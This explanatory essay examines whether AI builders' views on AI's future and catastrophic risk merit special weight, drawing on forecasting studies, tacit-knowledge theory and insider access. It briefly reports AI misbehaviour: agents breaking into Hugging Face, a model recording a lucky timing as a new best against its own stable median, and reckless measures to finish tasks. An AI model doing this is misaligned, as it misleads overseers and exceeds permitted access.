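# Do the people who build AI systems know where AI is heading?

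## What is being claimed when AI builders are said to deserve special weight?

Builders of artificial intelligence (AI) are people whose job is to design, train or test machine learning systems, in companies and in universities. Many of them also speak in public about matters well beyond that work, including whether machines will overtake people at most tasks, how soon, and whether the outcome could be a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Politicians and journalists often treat such statements as expert testimony. Builders themselves disagree about whether their expertise justifies this.

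In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026). Three weeks later Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's systems, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Someone who hears both men but doesn't train models has to decide how much weight, if any, their jobs add to their opinions.

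Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a pause in AI development, stressed in a post quoted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a similar argument in 2023, saying that the alarm bells were "loudest from the developers who designed it". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that Guterres treated one side of a divided profession as if it were the whole profession. The same reasoning would require Sanders to consider LeCun's calmer view, since LeCun has been building neural networks since the 1980s.

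### How developers make a large model, and who does which part

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts these strengths, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. Developers do not set them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. The companies that train the most capable general models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier laboratories.

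They publish little about how they work. The K2 Team at a university in Abu Dhabi, by contrast, released the data, code and training logs of six models along with *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest model is a convenient example.

Pretraining takes most of the computing power. The network receives passages of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The largest K2 model went through 15.1 trillion tokens. A bad choice at that scale is expensive, so the team settled the main choices beforehand with small experiments. Such planning leans on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's training error from its size, its data or its computing power. A common form is $L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$, where $L$ is the error, $C$ the computing power and $E$ a floor that no amount of computing removes; researchers estimate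 $E$, $a$ and $b$ from small runs and then read off the error of a model that nobody has trained yet. The K2 Team planned in a similar spirit when it picked its mix of training text. It went by the benchmark scores that it predicted for the full-sized model, and did not rely on the scores of small trial models. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, for comparing systems.)

After training on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, the model goes through post-training, much of it by reinforcement learning. The model acts in an environment, such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, a checking program scores the outcome, and the training algorithm makes successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team produced five specialist versions this way for work such as search and scientific reasoning, then merged them into one model in a few minutes.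 It then repaired the remaining weak spots by training on demonstrations. Post-training took 13.3 days in total.

During development, testers track a system's progress, catch abilities that have got worse and check safety before release. Their results are an imperfect guide to how the system will perform for users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often make a system look more useful than it turns out to be.

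No one person does all of this. The credits of *Olmo 3* (2025), another openly documented model, list separate groups for architecture and training method, for the base model's data and for the computing cluster, although several names recur and the team stresses that people worked across these boundaries. Builders therefore see quite different evidence in their daily work. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon watches error curves. An engineer who keeps thousands of chips running may seldom look at what the model writes, while a colleague in reinforcement learning sees the odd strategies it uses to score well. Academic scientists invent and test methods, often on smaller models. Safety researchers also count as builders when they train or test systems, though their knowledge tends to differ. In Field's survey of 111 specialists, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*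 (2025), they were more familiar with AI safety theory than academics and industry staff were, and slightly less familiar with machine learning.

The word "builder" leaves out some people whom the public takes for builders. Fisher and Severini observe that policymakers defer to a loose community of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers, but many of those executives and think-tank researchers don't train AI systems. Famous researchers may not work closely with the newest systems either. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum essay on LeCun and his fellow prizewinners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, credits the three with backing neural networks when few others did, but says they know less about the details of current models than the researchers who train them.

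### More weight than whom?

Giving AI builders special weight means giving their opinions more weight than those of an equally careful, well-read outsider. This outsider has never trained a large model but has read the technical papers, the laboratories' published test results and the main arguments about risk, and has thought about them as hard as the builder has. The average citizen would be too easy a comparison, because people who train models clearly know more about them than most of the public does. Suppose the outsider's opinion would lead a listener to raise an estimate of some danger from 5% to 7%, and the same opinion from a builder would lead the listener to raise it to 10%. The extra three percentage points are the special weight. If the listener would stop at 7% in both cases, the builder's opinion gets no special weight, however much the builder knows.

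Reasons that a listener can check carry the same weight whoever gives them. A builder's position therefore matters only for reports of things the listener cannot see and judgements the listener cannot test.

Well-read outsiders of this sort do exist. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range predictions, and a group of them joined subject experts in a forecasting tournament on threats to human survival. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the event, quotes one of these superforecasters, Peter McCluskey, who wrote afterwards that he seemed to know as much about AI risk as any of the subject experts he dealt with. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the 169 participants. His experience is some evidence that an outsider can keep up with specialists in risk, but it doesn't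 show how outsiders compare with builders.

### Three claims under one phrase

The most modest claim is that builders know more than other people about present systems, such as what a model can do, how its developers trained it, and which of its test results are misleading. LeCun was judging present systems when he spoke to Forlini about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He thought the agents had done what OpenAI asked, and he blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have contained them. People with access to the logs can test that explanation. LeCun does not work at OpenAI, however, so an unknown engineer there might be a better source on the incident than he is.

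Forecasting the next year or two takes additional knowledge, some of which a builder may have, such as which experiments are under way, how many chips will arrive and whether the last scaling law held up. The K2 Team's predicted benchmark scores are small forecasts that can be checked once training finishes. But the team controlled the data and the size of its own model. Someone forecasting the whole field has no such control and has to allow for competitors, chip supply and methods not yet invented.

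The boldest claim concerns trajectory questions, which are about where AI will go over years or decades and whether it will end in catastrophe. Much of this discussion turns on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fisher and Severini use the term loosely for AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks, whereas Field asked about systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Because definitions differ, two builders who give different dates for AGI may not disagree.

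Fisher and Severini, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argue that a detailed understanding of current AI is not enough to establish what a later AGI will be like. One of their examples is a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data. Kurzweil saw exponential growth in the record of technological progress, while Modis saw the middle of an S-curve, which climbs and then levels off. Data alone may not settle such a dispute. A standard S-curve has the form $K/(1+e^{-r(t-t_0)})$, where $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ the growth rate and $t_0$ the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly $Ke^{-rt_0}e^{rt}$, an exponential in which $K$ and $t_0$ appear only as a single combined constant. Early observations therefore fit a low ceiling reached soon and a high ceiling reached later about equally well.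 Modis once fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle near 72%, but in the United States it now stands at about 92%.

Builders do know something about what could limit AI progress. Fisher and Severini grant that resource shortages and limits on further scaling are highly technical matters on which the public has reason to defer. But a forecast for several decades also needs a view of what happens when one method stops producing gains and whether another replaces it, and builders can't get that from training runs.

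Claims about catastrophic risk rest on premises even further from engineering. The AI critic Gary Marcus accepted that Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies think. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) sees less reason to credit laboratory staff with special expertise on whether their fears are correct. He argues that even a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would need some way to kill every human being, and those who predict this seem to him to know nothing about how wars work. It is fair to expect knowledge of this kind from people who predict catastrophe, and also from people who offer confident reassurance. LeCun's lack of worry also depends on how companies and states would behave around systems more capable than today's, which designing neural networks does not teach.

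### The two arguments

The case for giving AI builders' views special weight is that they work with the systems every day and have seen earlier expectations come true or fail. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers, consider them well placed for this reason to make educated guesses about what comes next. Frontier laboratories also use some systems internally that outsiders never see, so someone who has read everything public may still be judging older models. Defenders can also point to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who kept working on neural networks through a barren period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s because of an intuition that most of their field did not share, and whose approach succeeded. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records a harsher version of the argument, that many leading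 safety researchers write no code and are therefore unqualified to judge the risk.

Opponents reply that forecasting is a different skill from building and that builders are a self-selected group. Grace and colleagues describe the people they surveyed as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that steer AI. Builders can also succeed without having understood why their approach would work. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* argues that the three men chose neural networks for their likeness to the brain, when the networks probably work for other reasons, and that like nearly everyone else they failed to foresee the pace of recent years. Hinton has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed". People also enter this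 work and stay in it partly because of what they expect from AI. Someone who thinks AGI impossible has little reason to join a company whose purpose is to build it, and someone who finds the danger intolerable may leave. Agreement among those who remain is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement in a group not selected by opinion. Both objections have little force against a builder's account of how a present system behaves, because colleagues can run the system and check.

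## What do builders know that is not written down?

Builders learn a good deal at work that never appears in technical papers, so outsiders can't learn it by reading. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge, which people show in skilled practice but don't, or can't easily, write down. If it improves the kind of judgement a builder is making, listeners have some reason to trust that judgement even when the builder can't fully explain it.

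### Why some knowledge stays unwritten

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall steers into the fall, and for a given lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone stay upright.

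In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins sorted tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unwritten. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but isn't, because its holders keep it secret or don't realise that someone else needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as a cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by taking part. For example, a cyclist in traffic relies on a local understanding of when drivers give way, which differs between cities. Collins had earlier followed laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser in the 1970s. None of them got one to work from published articles alone, and the teams that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser.

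Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), drawing on interviews at the American weapons laboratories. Designers there used computer codes that only approximate an explosion, and they learned when to trust the codes from older colleagues and test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design and testing stopped for a generation, the skill could be lost as its holders died, and their successors would partly have to reinvent the bomb even if they had the documents. Britain's later bomb programme offers some support. Although Britain had sent scientists to the wartime American project, it took more than five years from its decision in 1947 to its first test in 1952, longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also had less money and fewer staff, so missing tacit knowledge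 can explain only part of the delay.

The argument is about the ability to make something. A weapons designer's feel for the computer codes does not help them predict whether two governments will go to war, and knowing how to train a model may likewise not help someone foresee what AI will do to the world.

Little of an AI builder's skill is physical. Much of it is relational, meaning it could be written down but isn't, because companies guard their methods and engineers seldom write up what failed. Some is collective, such as a team's shared sense of which test scores to distrust. Companies could publish more of the relational part, and outsiders could then check it. An outsider would probably have to join a team to learn the collective part.

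### Unstable runs, data mixtures and research taste

In 2022, Susan Zhang and colleagues at Meta released a language model called OPT-175B along with its training logbook, which gave outsiders an unusual view of such work. Training used 992 chips for about two months. Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts, many of them after hardware failures.

Other restarts followed a divergence, in which the training error stops falling and shoots up. The team would return to an earlier saved copy of the model and resume with a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. The engineers noticed that divergences coincided with unusually large signals in the network's last layer, so they picked restart points where those signals were shrinking. At one stage they switched to a simpler training algorithm, saw progress stall and switched back.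 The run is now historical, but readers can still learn these remedies from the documents. The documents are less helpful for learning how to distinguish a harmless fluctuation in the error from the start of a divergence during a run.

Choosing the mixture of training text calls for similar judgement. Even with predicted scores to go by, the K2 Team had to decide which mixtures to try and which small-scale differences to take seriously. Small trials can mislead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI could speed up its own development, cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for pretraining by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. A method that brings a modest gain in a small trial may therefore bring a much larger one in a large run.

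Researchers call the broader skill research taste, the ability to judge which experiments and ideas are worth trying before the results are in. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the company uses its own models, describes taste as a sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests, includes an example of poor taste. Someone had asked the model to speed up a piece of code. After it stopped finding real improvements, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, and recorded one lucky timing of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. A researcher who had been misled by random variation in timings a few times would have stopped much earlier.

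### Practice with quick answers

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting it. The work must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had a long time to learn them from feedback. Machine learning research often meets both conditions. A small training run produces a result within hours or days, which the researcher compares with what they expected before starting the next run. Someone who settles one question a week gets about 50 corrections a year. Frontier laboratories run many such experiments. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

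Builders get less feedback on bigger decisions. A full-scale training run takes weeks or months, and few people ever make the final decisions on many of them. Changes of basic method are rarer still. According to Anthropic, ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Builders therefore get most of their experience from this incremental work, and may have seen one or two changes of method, or none.

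A forecast about 2040 offers no such practice. A researcher who waits for the result of each fourteen-year forecast before making another can complete fewer than three in a forty-year career. By the time each result arrives, the methods will probably have changed, so the lesson may not apply to the next forecast. Builders could still be good at long-range forecasts if their short-range skill carried over. Researchers can test a first step of that idea now by checking whether skill at running experiments carries over to predicting the results of someone else's.

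### Guessing which of two ideas will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether 25 researchers could tell which of two competing methods had won on more of a paper's benchmarks. The pairs of methods came from conference papers, with the results removed. One example was two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The participants worked in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and five were assigned to each of five topics. About 68% of them had published on their own topic. They spent about nine minutes on each judgement.

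The majority vote of the five researchers picked the winner in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), slightly worse than a coin toss. With so few pairs, luck can move the score by about 15 percentage points either way, so the researchers' true rate might be 60% but is unlikely to be 75%.

Wen and colleagues also calculated a score using only the best researcher on each topic, which raised the figure to 60.0%. But they picked the best researcher using the same pairs that they then scored. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best scorer would get about 69% right on average. The researchers' answers were not fully independent, which lowers that figure somewhat, but chance alone could still explain a score of 60%.

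This may not count heavily against research taste, because the participants read only summaries and couldn't run a quick trial or look at the code. Both methods in each pair had also appeared in a published paper, so most of the hopeless ideas, which taste may be best at spotting, had already been filtered out. Good researchers may be no better than others at guessing in advance, but better at interpreting the first results and changing course. That skill would be little help in forecasting the 2030s, because there are no results from that decade to interpret yet.

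The same study suggests that the knowledge may be less tacit than it seems. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with the winners marked and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The model did about as well as chance before the training. Afterwards it picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs and in 64.4% of the 45 that the researchers had judged. Published papers apparently contain patterns that no single paper spells out and few readers absorb. That makes some research taste relational, in Collins's terms, because a machine could recover it from text.

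The amount of feedback may explain much of the machine's lead. In an experiment that Wen and colleagues drew on, researchers needed an average of 103.4 hours to carry out one idea. At 2,000 working hours a year, a person would need about three centuries to collect 6,000 such results personally. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar effect. With data from public leaderboards, small models trained for the task matched or beat much larger general ones. The machine's advantage on truly new work is less certain. Wen and colleagues' system was right on 21 of 33 comparisons built from unpublished ideas, and random guessing would do at least that well about once in twelve attempts.

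### Judging what a tool does to one's own work

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial that tested whether people who use AI at work know how much it helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task.

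The quantity of interest was

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1,$$

which is negative when AI saves time. Becker and colleagues also asked machine learning specialists, some of them from frontier laboratories, and economists to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy.

| Who estimated, and when | People | Change in time with AI |
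|---|---|---|
| Machine learning experts, in advance | 54 | 38% less |
| Economists, in advance | 34 | 39% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 16 | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 16 | 20% less |
| Measured result | 16 | 19% more |

The developers worked more slowly with AI but still believed afterward that it had sped them up. Most of them were not builders in the sense used here, because they wrote software rather than trained models. The machine learning experts were builders, and their average forecast was within a percentage point of the economists'. This trial gave no evidence that building AI had helped them predict how useful it would be to other people.

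The developers could still tell, to some extent, which tasks would take longer. Their predictions of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time.

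Differences in feedback explain this combination fairly well. Programmers find out every day how long a task took. But in ordinary work they don't do the same task both with and without AI, so they never learn how long it would have taken the other way. Years of practice can make them better at estimating how long a task will take, but hardly any better at estimating how much AI changes that time. Many claims about AI's effects on the world also depend on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes.

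The slowdown finding is out of date for AI tools. METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took about 18% less time when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because enthusiasts had begun to avoid the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nonetheless concludes that more recent models do speed developers up materially.

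So the optimists of 2025 may have been right about the direction of change but some months early. That would be to their credit as forecasters, but it doesn't make their reports about their own work at the time accurate. Listeners rely on those reports when a builder speaks from experience.

### Two figures from Anthropic

More recent claims about builders' judgement come from Anthropic, a frontier laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues count two of its statistics among the best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. They report that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64% of research decisions, and that Anthropic's researchers estimate their own productivity has risen roughly fourfold.

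The 64% comes from Anthropic's study of 129 moments in real working sessions between January and March 2026. In each, a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, took a detour that proved unhelpful. Anthropic showed various models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

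Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement, and it warns that the result "isn't a like-for-like comparison" of human and model judgement. Cunningham and colleagues leave this warning out. If researchers go astray in one decision out of ten, the 64% covers only that one. The comparison was also uneven, because the researcher's step had a known outcome and nobody had carried out the model's suggestion. The test is better suited to comparing models with one another. The best model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, won 51% of the comparisons, so its suggestions were about as good as human choices already known to be poor. The rise to 64% by April 2026 is evidence that the models improved at this kind of decision, but not that they had overtaken their users.

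The fourfold gain comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the same kinds of project. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, and Cunningham and colleagues call the figure very likely an overestimate. Respondents had to guess how much they would have produced without AI, and developers in METR's first trial got that kind of guess wrong. But the models were much stronger by 2026, and some evidence of the change doesn't rely on self-reports. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain.

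Even an accurate figure for personal productivity would be of little help in predicting where AI is heading. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that for AI progress to begin accelerating without more human staff or computing power, research productivity would have to rise by at least 15% for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The Claude model they used for comparison scored about 16 points higher than Claude did in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, or 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The threshold depends on estimates of how fast methods improve as research effort grows and how much capability each improvement adds, and an engineer doesn't learn either number by working faster with Claude. In the system card, Anthropic similarly expects that doubling the pace of progress would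 take far more than doubling each person's productivity.

### How far the skill has been shown to reach

Builders' unwritten knowledge is most credible when it concerns a system they use all day. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. An official there reached this view by talking with employees and watching research work, and Anthropic admits that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible" when the model does so well on formal tests. This is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, and an outsider who had seen only the test scores could easily have concluded the opposite.

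Yet daily use doesn't always produce agreement. When Anthropic surveyed 18 people about the same model, one thought it could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents. Respondents named taste among the model's weaknesses.

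AI companies still leave the choice of research direction to people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) finds that laboratories have handed this choice, and decisions about whether to go ahead with costly or risky steps, to AI agents less than any other part of AI development. This suggests that the companies value their researchers' judgement, although they may also want a person to answer for the consequences. The finding doesn't show how often that judgement is right.

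Direct tests support builders' skill at prediction only for short tasks of their own. Programmers could tell which of their own tasks, typically about two hours long, would take longest. Researchers judging strangers' ideas, each of which might take weeks to carry out, did no better than chance in one small study. Machine learning experts who predicted the effect of AI tools on other people's work did no better than economists. These studies are few, and none tested how well frontier researchers predict the results of their own next experiments. A laboratory could test this with little effort by recording each prediction before the run starts. Until one does, an unexplained hunch deserves the most weight when it concerns a run the builder is watching. A hunch about someone else's project deserves much less, and these tests give no reason to trust a hunch about 2040 as much as one about a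 current run.

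## What do people inside frontier laboratories see before everyone else?

Some of a builder's advantage comes from access. Employees of a frontier laboratory can use models that nobody outside has tried, see the results of training runs, and hear about failed experiments. How much this access should count depends on what the private evidence is about and how long it stays private.

### What stays inside

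In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to estimate what he was missing as an outsider. He thinks employees' most valuable information is about safety work. For example, companies publish very little about how they carry out character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Employees also learn how their colleagues react to evidence that a model is misbehaving, and whether managers make good decisions under pressure. Outsiders find these things hard to judge, even though they aren't exactly secret.

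Buck ranks early knowledge of what new models can do second, and knowledge of technical methods last. Outsiders can study much of how training works because models with downloadable weights are not far behind the best private ones. But he lists exceptions. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training text, before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI's staff also learned early that more reinforcement learning on long sequences of actions would not be enough for massive gains. A negative result like this can correct a forecast, and a company has little reason to announce it.

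Some companies publish more detailed figures than others on how they use AI internally. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, but could quote only general descriptions from OpenAI and Google, such as OpenAI's statement that it uses AI in "practically all parts of the company".

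Some unpublished numbers bear directly on where AI is heading. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. Whether this could happen through better software alone depends partly on the returns to research effort, written $r$. Once AI does all the research, each improvement in AI adds to the research workforce, but further improvements also become harder to find. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, because the growing workforce more than offsets the added difficulty, and slows if $r$ is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

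A better estimate of $r$ would require records of how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. The limited data also suggest that an explosion driven by software is impossible if experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Frontier researchers may have evidence about both the spending and the experiments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic helped write the paper, yet it relies on published estimates and calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Confidentiality may have limited what they could contribute, but readers have no grounds for assuming that they know the answer and are withholding it.

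Most employees see much less than a chief scientist does. Companies restrict some information to particular teams, and their employees have no direct access to other companies' secrets. Buck guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is somewhat more than halfway from a well-connected outsider's to the chief executive's.

### How long it stays private

Four recent models give some idea of the delay.

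| Model | What insiders had | What outsiders got | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A model that had finished pretraining | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Early work, by November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, from 24 February 2026 | Test results, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity test results, by 6 August 2026 | First release, 3 September 2026 | At least 28 days |

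The first two gaps are Buck's. The others follow from dates published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Buck believes competition has shortened the delay, but the table exaggerates the change because its rows start at different stages. GPT-4's gap starts at the end of pretraining, while Mythos Preview's starts later, when Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. By then, the people training it had seen signs that it would be very capable. OpenAI hasn't said when its staff began using Astra, so that gap could be considerably longer than 28 days.

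Test results can also reach the public well before the model does. On 7 August OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had reached this conclusion about Astra only the night before. It confirmed the finding on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later. Outsiders therefore learned this important result almost as soon as OpenAI's leaders did, but had to wait nearly four weeks to try the model.

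Anthropic published the results for Mythos Preview but gave the model itself only to a small number of partners, so the public had to rely on the company's description of daily use. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes staff giving the model more freedom and less supervision than earlier models because it was so reliable, as well as rare cases in which it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. An employee who had used the model for six weeks could judge whether that description was fair.

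Buck estimated that a job at a frontier company would be as useful to him as a crystal ball that could see 2.5 months into the future. The company staff he asked gave a similar median, though he didn't run a proper survey. Buck hears rumours from friends at the companies, so someone who reads only published material would probably gain more from such a job.

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, an insider who is 2.5 months ahead sees systems that handle tasks $2^{2.5/4} \approx 1.5$ times as long as the tasks handled by systems that outsiders know about. This lead helps the insider predict the next product, but it covers only 7% of a three-year forecast and less than 2% of a forecast to 2040.

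Early news that a new method works can be much more informative than this calculation implies, because the calculation treats private evidence as a few extra points on a steady curve. OpenAI trained its o1 model by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and its staff knew about the work for ten months while most of the industry was still talking about larger models. They had better reason than outsiders to expect rapid gains in mathematics and programming. But Buck notes that the reaction to ChatGPT surprised even the people who had worked on it, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than most employees of American companies had expected. Employees couldn't learn from their own company's experiments what a competitor would build or how the public would respond.

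### The claim that a few hundred people can see what is coming

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much stronger claim for insiders in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was about to happen. He considered AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. Yet he said the essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Its central argument extended public trends in computing power and efficiency. If those few hundred people did see further than others, he gave little sign that secret data was the reason, and they may simply have taken the public trends more seriously.

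Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued the opposite in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, a December 2024 essay. News outlets had just reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were having trouble with their next models. Industry leaders who had promised years of gains from larger models were suddenly promoting a different approach, in which a model does more computation when it answers a question. Narayanan and colleagues thought the speed of this change showed that insiders had been guessing like everyone else.

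They accept that insiders have private information but put the advantage at "at most a few months", because several companies are close to the frontier and some publish their models and methods. They consider this minor for a three-year forecast. They also give little weight to insiders' technical expertise, since universities have plenty of it, simple extrapolation requires little of it, and business and social factors do at least as much to determine where AI goes. They add that company insiders have a commercial interest in what they say. Finally, they point out that insiders had hinted for years that the public would be alarmed if it knew what they knew, but when whistleblowers came forward, they revealed new facts only about OpenAI's safety procedures. On the dangers of the models themselves, the whistleblowers mostly relied on the same speculation as everyone else.

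Buck's estimate of 2.5 months supports Narayanan and colleagues' view of the typical advantage. The ten months of secrecy around o1 are evidence against their view, because OpenAI's researchers knew which method was likely to drive the next round of progress and most outsiders didn't. Ten months is more than a quarter of the period covered by a three-year forecast. The argument is stronger for forecasts of a decade or more, and for AI's effects on society, where knowing about a training method early helps little.

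Two of the three, Kapoor and Narayanan, still held this view of the lead in May 2026, when they wrote that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. That same month, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt turned out to be many thousands of lines long. Google didn't release the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agents had copied existing programs, while Google's engineers could check. This sort of advantage lasts until the company shares its records, even if that takes longer than a few months, but it concerns only what one system did on one occasion.

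### What 25 researchers thought about automating their own work

If private evidence changes people's expectations, researchers inside the laboratories should see the future differently from those outside. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found such a difference in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, and nine were academics, ranging from doctoral students to professors. The other five were two researchers at large technology companies, a startup founder and two people at non-profits.

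Seventeen participants described a similar progression, in which AI first speeds up human programmers, then takes over parts of a research project and finally runs whole projects. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Participants disagreed more about whether existing methods will lead to that automation. Most of the current frontier researchers saw a fairly clear path of steady improvement. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. Former frontier researchers had mixed views, while the other five participants mostly expected major obstacles. Field and colleagues describe this pattern in words and a chart, without giving counts for each group.

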